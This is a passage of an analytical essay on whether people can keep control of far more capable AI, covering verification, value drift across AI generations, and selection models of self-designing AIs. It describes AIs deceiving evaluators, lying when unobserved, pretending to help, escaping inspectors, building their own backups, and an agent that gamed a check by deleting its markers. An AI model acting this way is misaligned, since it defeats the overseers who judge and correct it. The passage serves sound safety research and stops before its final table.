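| Citizen | All citizens together, by law | Vote, sue or organise with others |

Writers who want AIs to care for people often imagine humanity in something like a child's position. A good parent makes decisions that a four-year-old can't understand, and the child is better off for it. But people accept this partly because it ends. Parents are supposed to prepare the child to manage without them, and most people would be horrified by parents who kept a healthy son dependent until he was sixty. If AIs stay smarter than humanity forever, humanity will never be ready to take over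 from them.

A pet's dependence doesn't end either. A dog may have an excellent life, with better food and medicine than its wild relatives get. But its owner decides whether it has puppies and when it dies, and breeders have changed whole breeds to suit people's tastes. Whether such a life would be good enough for people depends partly on how much it matters to control one's own life.

Clients keep more control. A surgeon may know far more about kidneys than you ever will, but you decide whether to have the operation and can go to another surgeon. You keep that control only if there are other surgeons, they don't all protect one another, and you can still pay.

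Citizens don't have to be clever or useful to have rights. Americans who struggle to read a driving licence have the same vote as a physics professor, and courts protect their savings too. So a large and lasting difference in ability doesn't rule out equal rights. But people uphold one another's rights partly because they fear they could be the next to lose them, and AIs might not share that fear.

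The physicist Anthony Aguirre doubts that people could keep control of a superintelligence. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he compared them to a fern controlling General Motors. Unlike a fern, the shareholders of General Motors do control it, even though few of them could design a gearbox, because they can say what they want, read the accounts and replace the board. But their control depends on being able to tell accurate accounts from false ones, and a board far cleverer than every auditor could falsify the accounts without being caught.

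### Checking work you couldn't have done

A weaker mind can sometimes check a stronger one's answer. You may not be able to work out which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 8,633, but if someone tells you 89 and 97, you can confirm it in a minute, however clever or dishonest that person is. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it, but warns that both could still take more intelligence than the cleverest person has.

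In his example, a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Checking the claim means following every possible defence. If the opponent has three possible replies after each of the first 11 moves, there are 177,147 lines. Each is easy to follow, and a simple program could check them all. Mathematicians already use such programs. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. A reader can then trust a proof too long for anyone to follow, if people understand the statement it proves and trust the checking program.

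This kind of check needs a clear standard that people can state in advance. If a bridge has to carry 40 tonnes, engineers can load it with 40 tonnes before anyone drives across. There is no such test for whether a constitution will be good for our grandchildren. By the time they can judge it, it may be too late to change, and the AI might have persuaded them to like it.

Having an AI explain its decisions helps less than one might hope. Yampolskiy imagines an AI that approves mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. People wouldn't learn much from a list of all hundred facts and their weights. They could follow an explanation that named only the two most important, but it would leave out 98 others that might have changed the decision.

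Random checks can catch a fault that occurs often. Suppose 1 percent of an AI's decisions are bad and people can recognise a bad one after investigating it. If they investigate 300 randomly chosen decisions, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one. Random checks fail if the AI can tell which decisions people are likely to investigate, or if it makes ten million harmless decisions and then one that disables the power grid.

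People could also ask rival AIs to find mistakes in one another's work. A person who could never find the flaw in a thousand-page plan might recognise it once an AI pointed to the right line. Yampolskiy is surprised that anyone proposes having people judge competing explanations, because an advanced AI could tailor its explanation to the judge's weaknesses. The method is safest where a person can test the last step herself, as with a sum or a measurement, and much less safe where she has to decide which of two brilliant AIs sounds more honest.

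Like trial and error, checking helps only while people can still act on what they find.

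## Do values last from one AI generation to the next?

People who can no longer overrule AIs have to rely on the AIs' goals, including the goals of AIs they didn't build themselves. Even if an AI serves people well for its whole working life, its hundredth successor might not.

Some people expect a long line of AIs to end up at least as far from its original values as humans are from their fish ancestors of several hundred million years ago. Each generation of those ancestors closely resembled its parents, yet their descendants worship Jesus, forbid children to say certain words, and fight for the prestige of their nations. Similarly, each AI might pass on its goals almost perfectly, and the last one could still have no interest in what humans wanted in the 2020s. AIs could change even more than our ancestors did, because humans still have to eat, breathe and breed as fish do, and AIs don't.

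But no fish tried to keep its descendants fishlike. Although cells repair many copying errors in their DNA, nothing in nature compares a newborn with an ancestor from a million years earlier and corrects the difference. An AI, by contrast, could store an exact copy of its goals, test a successor against that copy in thousands of situations, and scrap the successor if it failed.

An AI can store its goals more easily than it can pass them on. If the goals are spread across billions of weights and the successor has a different design, nobody can simply copy them across. Someone would have to translate them, perhaps inexactly, into the new design. The AI would also have to understand its own goals well enough to recognise them in a different kind of mind.

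Powerful AIs might also stop weaker ones from drifting, but this would last only if their successors kept the goals that led them to do it. A regime strict enough to prevent all cultural, biological and artificial evolution might be worse than the drift, especially if some drift is harmless, as Hanson suspects.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI has a reason not to build a successor if it is unsure the successor would share its goals. But it might still take the risk. Suppose a successor would have three times the resources and a 10 percent chance of having different goals. On average, 2.7 times as many resources would serve the original goals, so an AI that cares only about the average would build it. If every successor takes the same risk, the chance that the original goals survive is 12 percent after 20 handovers and 0.5 percent after 50. A more cautious AI would stop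 early, unless it feared that a rival would keep going.

### A model of drift

A simple model shows how much correction matters. Let d be an AI's deviation, measured as the percentage of important decisions it would make differently from what its founders would have wanted on reflection. Each handover adds a points of new deviation, and each generation removes a fraction c of the deviation it inherits. The next generation's deviation is then

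(1 − c)d + a.

If each handover adds 1 percentage point of deviation (a = 1) and nobody corrects any of it, deviation reaches 100 percent after 100 generations. If correction removes 20 percent of the deviation each generation (c = 20 percent), deviation settles near 5 percent, because 20 percent of 5 points is 1 point, which is as much as the next handover adds. In general, deviation settles at a/c.

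| Handovers | No correction | 20% correction towards the founders' goals | 20% correction towards the parent's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 5% | 3.4% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.5% | 8% |
| 20 | 20% | 4.9% | 16% |
| 100 | 100% | 5% | 80% |

In the last column, each AI compares its successor with itself instead of with the founders' goals. It regards its own goals as correct, so it removes a fifth of the new deviation but none of the deviation it inherited. A carpenter who uses each plank as the template for the next has the same problem. Every plank matches the one before, but the hundredth may not fit the floor. He would do better to measure them all against the first.

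The standard can also be wrong. If the people or AIs doing the correcting aim at goals 30 points away from the founders', and new deviation adds to that error, the line settles at 35 percent. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "evaluator drift" for changes in the criteria that people or AIs use to judge updates. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, they may reinforce its blind spots. For example, an evaluator that fails to notice flattery will approve flattering answers, and its replacement may then learn to treat those answers as examples of good ones.

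The model assumes that each handover shifts values in the same direction. If the shifts were random, they would partly cancel out, and the typical deviation after 100 uncorrected handovers would be about 10 percent instead of 100. Competition or a shared flaw in training would make the shifts less random. The model also treats all decisions alike, including the decision whether to accept correction. An AI that gets only that decision wrong can reduce c to zero for all its descendants.

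### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI has to know its successor's goals to correct it, but the successor may be too clever for it to predict. You can't predict every move a chess champion will make unless you can play as well as she does, but you can still be confident that she will try to win. An AI needs the same kind of confidence about its successor's goals.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, so the same goals repeat like tiles on a floor. In the version that LessWrong's *tiling agents* summarises, an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that their conclusions will all be true.

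An AI that acts only when it has proved an action safe might want to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It would need a general guarantee that anything the successor proves safe is safe, because it can't know the successor's future proofs in advance and check each one. If both use the same rules of reasoning, the AI has to prove that its own rules of reasoning never lead to a false conclusion.

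Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. A consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The AI can therefore approve conclusions it has reached itself, but it can't trust its successor's conclusions in general. This defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor, which was to reach conclusions the AI couldn't. The AI could give the successor slightly weaker rules, which it can prove reliable. But the successor would have to do the same to its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

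Real AIs rarely act on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper also sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected value keep their properties over time.

An agent that relies on probabilities still has to be extremely reliable if it expects many handovers. To have a 99 percent chance of preserving its goals through 100 handovers, it must keep the chance of failure at each one to about one in 10,000. A mind that planned to rewrite itself a billion times would need a failure chance of about one in 100 billion per rewrite to have the same 99 percent chance. Ordinary reasoning is nowhere near that reliable, so such a mind would need either something like proof or far fewer rewrites.

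*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the formal results on preserving goals apply to idealised agents. It treats as an open question whether those results extend to language models that revise themselves many times.

### When AIs design their descendants

Even if some AIs choose their successors carefully, others may leave more descendants. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts the mathematics of natural selection to this situation. In living things, most mutations are small and random, and a later mutation can undo an earlier one. But an AI might design a successor that shares almost nothing with it, and later AIs are unlikely to recreate an earlier program exactly. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as a tree that keeps branching and never loops back.

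Each program in the tree has some chance of designing each possible successor. People don't control those chances, but they do control the program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power they give to its descendants. They might base this amount on how well the program does its job, or on how good it seems when they talk to it.

A program with high fitness can still do poorly in the long run. Suppose program A gets enough computing power for its line to grow fourfold in one generation, but the line never grows again. Program B's line grows by only 10 percent, but does so every generation. B's line overtakes A's after 15 generations, and after 100 it is more than 3,000 times as large as A's.

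Harris calls a line's average growth factor over the very long run its "lineage exponent", which is 1 for A and 1.1 for B. To calculate it, he takes the average fitness of the program's descendants in each generation, multiplies the averages for n generations together, and takes the nth root as n grows. A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's exponent already includes all the growth in the descendant's line. If a branch's exponent falls below the best available, its share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing.

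Fitness doesn't necessarily rise over time. If each program designs only one successor, and each successor is a little worse than its parent, fitness can fall to zero. People can choose only among the designs that AIs produce, and in this case no design is better than its parent.

Harris proves that average fitness rises to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and makes only more copies of itself. If that chance is 5 percent, 95 percent of an unusually good program's offspring may be failures, but the rest keep its fitness. Their line grows faster than the lines of worse programs and gradually crowds them out. This repeats whenever a better program appears, until nearly all programs are close to the limit.

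Locking isn't enough without an upper limit, because each new design may be so successful that its offspring outnumber every older copy, even if most of those offspring are useless.

A locked copy of the first AI would keep that AI's goals, but locking alone wouldn't keep those goals common, because selection favors the fittest designs rather than the oldest. If the first AI has a fitness of 1.9 and a later one has a fitness of 2, the first AI's line shrinks by 5 percent relative to its rival's in each generation. If the two lines start out equal in size, the first AI's will be only 0.6 percent as large as its rival's after 100 generations. People would have to give it extra resources to keep it common. Still, a single locked copy could serve as the standard for later AIs, as long as people could still make them match it.

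### Why deception might spread

Harris also considers AIs that can gain fitness in two ways, by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumes that the two gains add together and that AIs can acquire either trait without the other. If the conditions for rising fitness hold, evolution then maximises both.

Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 units of fitness and deception at most 3, so an honest AI can reach 10 and a deceptive one 13. If two lines of AIs at these limits start with equal shares, the honest line's share falls to about 7 percent after ten generations. This can happen without any AI planning it, because people give more computing power to the AIs that impress them most, and some of those AIs impress people by deceiving them.

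The outcome would be different if deception made AIs less capable, or if evaluators caught enough deceptive AIs and shut them down. If deceptive AIs lost more than 3 units on average from getting caught, the honest line would win. People therefore don't have to catch every lie, but a clever AI may keep that loss small by lying only when nobody is likely to notice.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that AIs gain nothing by fooling human judges. But AIs can fool tests too. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code, got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the check relied on. Objective tests also leave out much of what people care about. It's much harder to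 score whether an AI would be kind to people who had no power over it than whether a program sorts a list correctly.

The model assumes that AIs don't communicate, form alliances, merge their code, or change their designs in response to what people do. It also assumes that people control the computing power. If AIs controlled it, they might no longer gain anything from deceiving people or from serving them.

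### Faster change, in either direction

Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which a population can adapt. For example, a plant's seeds might sprout either early or late, in a climate where only one of the two works in any given year. Early sprouting used to work in 40 percent of years, and now it works in 60 percent. A line of plants does best in the long run if 60 percent of its seeds sprout early, matching the new odds. One plant in 10,000 already does this. The others still follow the old odds, so their numbers grow more slowly than they could.

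| Kind of adaptation | How the population changes | Generations until only 1% of the lost growth remains |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The better-adapted line spreads, and no line changes its behaviour | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other line also learns, closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation, and passes on what it learned | 22 |
| Agent-directed | It also tries a variant each generation, which closes up to half of the gap before the learning starts | 6.2 |

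In the Lamarckian case, the gap between a line's behaviour and the best behaviour shrinks by 10 percent each generation. The growth the line loses is roughly proportional to the square of this gap, so cutting the loss to 1 percent of its initial value means cutting the gap to a tenth. This takes 22 generations, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. An agent that tries ten variants each generation and keeps the best needs 3.9. Lo and Zhao chose these numbers as an illustration, but they also prove that the three kinds of adaptation have the same order of speed whenever learning is effective enough.

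AIs that direct their own improvement could therefore adapt very quickly. But they have no direct information about the right behaviour, so they rely on an evaluator to identify the best variant. If the evaluator has the wrong target, they approach that target just as quickly, and trying more variants gets them there sooner, while their scores keep improving.

Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake in this model, because a few individuals already have the right behaviour and reproduce faster. But the correction is slowest when the evaluator is nearly right. If the evaluator aims for 55 percent early sprouting instead of 60, the well-adapted line grows only about 0.5 percent faster per generation, by Lo and Zhao's formula. A line that starts as one in 10,000 would then take about 1,800 generations to make up half the population, while the agent gets close to 55 percent in fewer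 than ten.

In the real world, nobody guarantees that a well-adapted line will exist, or that selection will favour what people want. People would have to notice the error and correct it as fast as AIs produce new generations. If a generation takes a week and a government inquiry takes two years, the AI it set out to study will be 104 generations out of date when it reports.

### Who builds the next generation now?

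AIs already do much of the work of building their successors. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures may be too high.

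OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

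These figures measure work rather than control over goals. An AI can write nearly all the code for its successor while people choose the training data, run the tests and decide whether to release it. But supervision becomes harder as the AI does more, because a person who may understand every change when reading ten a day probably won't when approving a thousand.

Developers also hope to have AIs do alignment research. In the drift model, this could increase c, the fraction of inherited deviation that each generation removes, because thousands of AI researchers could look for faults that a small human team would miss. But an AI whose goals are slightly wrong could also change the standard, by designing tests for its successor that count its own mistakes as correct. Developers could reduce this risk by having people, older models and models from other companies check the tests, though these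 checkers would miss any fault they all shared.

### Six models rewriting their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could write a draft, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, then adopt the draft, reject it, or declare that no further change was needed. Whenever it adopted a draft, it left a note for the next version.

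Stroganov told the model to make itself better in some runs and happier in others, and let it decide what those words meant. In the remaining runs, he gave it no goal. He ran every combination of model and instruction three times, for 54 runs in all. Most runs could last up to 20 rounds, but he extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop (of 9) | Average number of rounds (counting at most 20 per run) | Drafts rejected |
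|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 4% |

The choice of model seemed to matter more than the instruction, although the models stopped most often when given no goal (15 of 18 runs) and least often when told to improve (7 of 18). GPT-4o was still making changes in round 101. In one round, it wrote of a "remarkable evolution" after mostly replacing some adjectives and headings.

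Stroganov then checked whether the changes made a difference. For a sample of changes in the improvement runs, five of the models answered the same question under the old and new prompts, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available. GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell the answers apart in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the older prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons and the newer one in 3. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the newer one in 7 of 10, but most of those wins came from its first change. Each model judged its own answers, and a different judge might have chosen differently.

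The models' stated values changed much less than the wording of their prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in at least five of each model's nine runs, usually from the first prompt. GPT-4o kept this vocabulary for all 101 rounds, even though about 30 percent of the distinct words in its prompt were new each round. No model adopted deception, power or harm as a value.

There was some drift, however. In 22 of the 54 runs, a prompt dropped all mention of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after an earlier prompt had included it. When GPT-4o had to make itself happier, it began by noting that it was an AI without human emotions. By the tenth round it no longer mentioned being an AI, and its final prompts read like advice on human wellness.

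The experiment is weak evidence about whether values pass from one generation to the next, because it tested prompts rather than weights. The same model wrote every version. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without letting them rewrite anything, and each model's later prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's. The weights may therefore have pulled each new prompt back towards the same values, but a real successor would have new weights.

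The experiment also didn't test how the models behave, and a model can still lie after reading a prompt that praises honesty. Only one run went past 20 rounds. Each model was run three times per instruction, so a single different result would have changed its stopping rate for that instruction by 33 percentage points. Stroganov also acknowledges that Claude, one of the models he studied, helped write the paper.

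The way the models tested their changes is a less noticeable finding, but it may matter more for real successors. They wrote 631 notes about their changes and tests during the improvement runs, and never considered in them that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. They typically judged a draft by one conversation per test. If a new AI behaves differently in 1 percent of cases, one conversation has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. An AI that tested its successor this way would miss almost all of the deviation in the drift model.

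### What would settle the question?

A better experiment would let models train their successors, so that the weights changed at every handover. Small models need so little compute that researchers could run such a chain for 100 generations and repeat it many times. In some chains, each model would correct its successor towards its own goals. In others, people or an unchanged copy of the first model would correct each successor. The remaining chains would have no correction.

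The test would need long chains of handovers. In the drift model, deviation after five handovers is 5 percent without correction and 3.4 percent with correction towards the founders' goals, a difference that a noisy test could easily miss. After 20 handovers, the figures are 20 percent and 4.9 percent, which would be much easier to tell apart.

Researchers could test Harris's prediction about deception in the same experiment. They would have human judges choose which models get successors in half of the chains, and use automatic tests to choose in the other half. If he is right, models in the human-judged chains would become better at fooling people, while models in the other chains might become better at gaming the tests.

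Measuring the deviation may be the hardest part. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index", which combines several signals, including changes in a model's vocabulary. The index could give an early warning, but Stroganov's results show that a model can replace much of its wording without a noticeable change in its answers. A model could also keep the right words but behave differently. Researchers would therefore need to observe what the models do, for example by giving each generation a chance to cheat when nobody seems to be watching. They would have to keep these tests out of the training data and regularly write new ones, so that the models didn't learn to recognise them.

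If deviation kept rising in small models even when a locked copy of the first model corrected them, nobody should rely on the values of the first superhuman AIs to last. If deviation levelled off, that would be encouraging, but would show only that the correction works on models people can still understand and overrule. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with correctors weaker than the models they correct, and measure how large the difference in ability can get before deviation rises again.

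## Would selection favour AIs that help people?

Developers can correct an AI's successors only while they control them. After that, the behaviour of AIs will depend largely on which ones leave the most copies, so selection will favour kindness to people only if it helps an AI spread. Needing people isn't enough to make an AI kind, because a tapeworm needs its host and still harms it. This is a problem for Butler's view that machines would treat people kindly because they needed them.

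### Why selection might favour selfish AIs

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection probably wouldn't favour AIs that help people. He claims that natural selection may largely shape AIs and that it usually produces selfish behaviour. If so, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

AIs already meet the conditions for selection, since they vary, inherit traits from earlier models and spread at different rates. They can inherit traits without biological reproduction, because developers can reuse an older model's code or training data, and a new model can imitate an old one.

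To show why selfishness tends to win, Hendrycks describes lions that kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs wouldn't last, because the killers would have more cubs of their own. Something similar could happen to AIs without anyone intending it. An AI told only to avoid getting caught breaking the law has an advantage over one that must never break it. Being hard to remove is also an advantage. If a company can switch off one AI with a click but would have to stop work for a month to remove another, the second is more likely to be running next year, even if it is worse at its job.

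Millidge points out that competition has also produced kindness, but Hendrycks doubts that the causes of that kindness would make AIs kind to people. People will have few favours to offer far more capable AIs, just as ravens have few to offer us. An AI's closest relatives are other AIs, so an urge to help relatives wouldn't protect people. A group of AIs might also do better without slow human members.

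AIs might also reason their way to morality. That would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs choose to act on them. An AI that accepted utilitarianism, for instance, might replace people with digital minds that need less energy to be happy.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends, so an AI that takes over someone's job can be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, also applies the term to AIs that help people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. By this standard, a washing machine is selfish if it puts a laundry out of business, and people could live happily with a lot of selfishness of this kind. The argument for catastrophe works only if selection also favours more harmful kinds,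 such as deceiving owners or resisting shutdown. Whether it does depends on who does the selecting.

### Are AIs more like lions or dogs?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that people do the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit traits and have different numbers of puppies, so they meet Hendrycks's conditions for selection just as lions do. But breeders have often prevented dogs that attack people from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient.

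Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Today's AIs are domesticated by that test, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but then draws conclusions that hold only when people aren't doing the selecting.

Competition between companies needn't change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad safety records and regulators set standards. But Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army may want lethal AIs just as some breeders want vicious dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power.

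In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry treats evolution as a possible source of danger, calling selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures. He is less convinced by the more popular argument that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to preserve itself and seek power.

The comparison with dogs works less well if customers can't tell which AIs lie as easily as breeders can tell which dogs bite. Harris found that deception can spread if it impresses evaluators. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good answer for deliberate deception, but an AI can flatter people without any hidden motive, and customers may still choose it over an honest one.

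Domestication can also weaken gradually. An AI might first repair itself, then pay for its own computers, and only much later decide how many copies of itself to make. Lo and Zhao model this intermediate stage, in which AIs still depend on people for part of their reproduction.

### Helpfulness as insurance

In their model, each copy of an AI either uses all its resources to make more copies or uses some of them to help people. Helping slows a lineage's growth a little, which gives selfish lineages an advantage in ordinary times. But copies in the same lineage share weights, data centres and power supplies, so a single faulty update or cyberattack can disable them all at once. People then decide which copies to restore. If they prefer the copies that helped them, helpfulness works like insurance against such disasters.

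Copies inherit a probability of helping. If a lineage's probability is 80 percent, about 80 percent of its copies help in each generation, and both the helpful and the selfish copies pass on the same 80 percent probability. Lineages with a better mix of helpful and selfish copies grow faster over many generations, without the AIs planning it or knowing that helping can benefit their lineage.

The following example is invented and uses simpler numbers than Lo and Zhao do. In 80 percent of periods, nothing goes wrong, and selfish copies double while helpful ones multiply by 1.5. In the other 20 percent, a failure disables every copy, and people restore only the helpful ones. If f is the share of copies that help, the lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.5f in a normal period and by f in a period with a failure.

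| Share that helps (f) | Normal period | Period with a failure | Size after 8 normal periods and 2 failures, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| 20% | × 1.9 | × 0.2 | 6.8 |
| 50% | × 1.75 | × 0.5 | 22.0 |
| 80% | × 1.6 | × 0.8 | 27.5 |
| 100% | × 1.5 | × 1 | 25.6 |

The entirely selfish lineage multiplies by 1.6 on average, more than any other, but the first failure wipes it out. Since growth multiplies from one period to the next, the lineage that eventually becomes largest is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. That average is

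0.8 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.2 ln(f).

A lineage's long-run growth rate is highest when the gain from slightly raising f, the share of copies that help, equals the loss. The gain is 0.2/f and the loss is 0.4/(2 − 0.5f), so the best share is f = 0.8. After 100 periods with 20 failures, a lineage in which 80% of copies help is about twice as large as one in which all of them do.

Helping people works as insurance for an AI lineage only if people favour the copies that helped them. If helpful AIs make people much richer but people then restore copies at random, selfish lineages get just as much of the extra help without contributing to it, so selection favours no helpfulness at all. Butler's hope therefore requires both that AIs depend on people and that people treat helpful and selfish AIs differently.

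### How accurately people must choose

People will sometimes restore a selfish copy by mistake and leave a helpful one switched off. Lo and Zhao let s be the probability that people restore a helpful copy, and 1 − s the probability that they restore a selfish one. If p is the chance of a failure, c the fraction of normal growth that a copy gives up by helping, and a the AIs' capacity to restore themselves divided by people's capacity to restore them, the best helpful share is

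p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

with anything below zero counting as zero and anything above 1 as 1.

In the example, p is 0.2, c is 0.25 and a is zero. If people choose with 90 percent accuracy, the best helpful share falls from 80 to 70 percent. At 75 percent accuracy it is 40 percent. At two-thirds it is zero, so AIs would have no reason to help even though people were right twice as often as they were wrong.

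The rarer failures are, the more accurately people need to choose. If a failure happens in 2 percent of periods and helping reduces growth by 10 percent, people need to choose with more than about 86 percent accuracy. Even with perfect accuracy, only 20 percent of copies would help, because lineages gain little from insuring against a rare failure.

Rewards in normal times can work much better. Suppose people also give the copies they favour extra resources worth a fraction B of normal growth. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, every copy in the best lineage helps. For example, if helping reduces growth by 25 percent, the reward must be at least 25 percent with perfect accuracy, or about 31 percent with 90 percent accuracy. People don't have to wait for a disaster to give these rewards, and developers already decide which AIs get more computing power.

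People could also cause the failures themselves. Lo and Zhao count a coordinated shutdown as a failure, so a regular review in which every AI had to stop and earn its restart might have a similar effect. That would work only while people could still stop the AIs.

### When AIs need people less

Helping people becomes less of an advantage to AIs as they learn to recover without people. In the example with perfect accuracy, some copies might be able to restore themselves whether or not they helped. People would then restore the helpful copies among the rest.

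| Selfish copies that can restore themselves | Best helpful share |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 0% |

At 50 percent, selfish copies can still lose half their number in each failure, but their faster growth between failures makes up for the losses. In Lo and Zhao's case with rarer failures, helpfulness disappears even sooner, once AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can. So AIs could lose their reason to help people long before they stopped needing them.

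The change could also be abrupt. Suppose a lineage can spend resources either on helping people or on building its own backups. It will choose whichever restores more copies for the same resources. In the example, the lineage gives up 20 percent of its normal growth to help people. Once backups become even slightly more effective than helping people, the best lineage still gives up 20 percent, but spends all of it on backups. After years of steady help, people would have little warning of the switch.

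This can happen even if AIs don't get better at repairing themselves. Suppose AIs can restore a tenth of their copies on their own, and people can restore another eight-tenths if all the AIs help them. The best share of helpful AIs is then 70 percent. If the AI population grows eightfold while people's capacity stays the same, people can restore only another tenth, and the best share falls to zero. In this example, the AI population would grow by about 10 percent a period even without human help, so it would keep rising and helpfulness would eventually disappear for good.

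### Who would pay to choose well?

Checking which AIs have helped takes money and effort, and everyone may share the benefit. For example, one of a thousand companies that use AIs might spend $1 million on careful checks that make AIs more helpful, which is worth $50 million spread equally over all the companies. Together the companies gain far more than the checks cost, but the one that paid for them gets back only $50,000, the same as each rival that paid nothing.

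Lo and Zhao show that if the benefit of careful checking is entirely shared, people who check carefully lose out to those who don't, until no careful people are left. Helpful AIs then disappear too, even if AIs still depend completely on people. If careful people keep part of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many of them there are at the start. A few careful people have little effect on the AIs and get almost nothing back. Once enough people check, AIs become more helpful, those who check benefit more, and more people start checking.

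In this result, careful and careless people are inherited types that reproduce at different rates. Real people can change their minds much faster than such types can spread, and they often pay for shared benefits through taxes. For example, a public inspector checks restaurant kitchens so that customers don't each have to. A government could similarly inspect AIs, so the problem is less hopeless than it is in the model. But companies that earn money from selfish AIs would have a strong reason to weaken the inspections.

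### Enough helpfulness for people to survive

Even if selection favours some helpfulness, people may need more. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies make the human population grow faster and selfish ones make it grow more slowly, with both effects increasing as AIs outnumber people. If those effects can grow without limit, people need a helpful share above

harm per selfish copy / (benefit per helpful copy + harm per selfish copy).

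If a selfish copy does as much harm as a helpful copy does good, half the copies must help. If it does three times as much harm, 75 percent must help. A lineage whose best share is 70 percent would then lead to human decline, even though most of its copies help. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population eventually falls towards zero if the helpful share stays below the requirement and AIs can outgrow people without human help.

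If selfish AIs can't restore themselves at all, people are safer. As the human population declined, people would restore fewer AIs, so failures would shrink the AI population and it would do less harm. In the model, people then never die out completely.

When AIs can restore themselves, the outcome also depends on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random failures. Within ten human generations, helpfulness rose above the level people needed in 52 percent of the runs. In one successful run, AIs failed five times in the first generation, compared with once in an unsuccessful run. Failures kept the AI population small for longer, while people became more numerous and better able to reward helpfulness.

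Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions about how often failures happen, how much AIs give up by helping, how accurately people choose and how much help they need. They assumed that AIs couldn't restore themselves. Selection favoured enough helpfulness in 2.4 percent of combinations. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration and nobody knows the real values, so this figure isn't an estimate of the chance of survival. When they added a reward equal to 20 percent of normal growth, the figure rose to 36.4 percent, which suggests that rewarding AIs in normal times could matter a great deal.

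### Why harsher penalties can backfire

People can also punish selfish AIs directly by denying them computing power or refusing to release them. But rewards and punishments can encourage pretence. Hendrycks tells the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that rescued a drowning child from the Seine and got a steak. The dog then rescued more children, until people noticed that it was pushing them in.

Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of AI. One is openly selfish, another helps, a third is selfish but pretends to help, and the last escapes by copying itself to where inspectors have no control. In their example, helping lowers an AI's growth by 10 percent, pretending by 15 percent and escaping by 20 percent. Inspectors misjudge 10 percent of the AIs that don't pretend or escape. The table gives each kind's growth compared with a selfish AI that nobody punishes.

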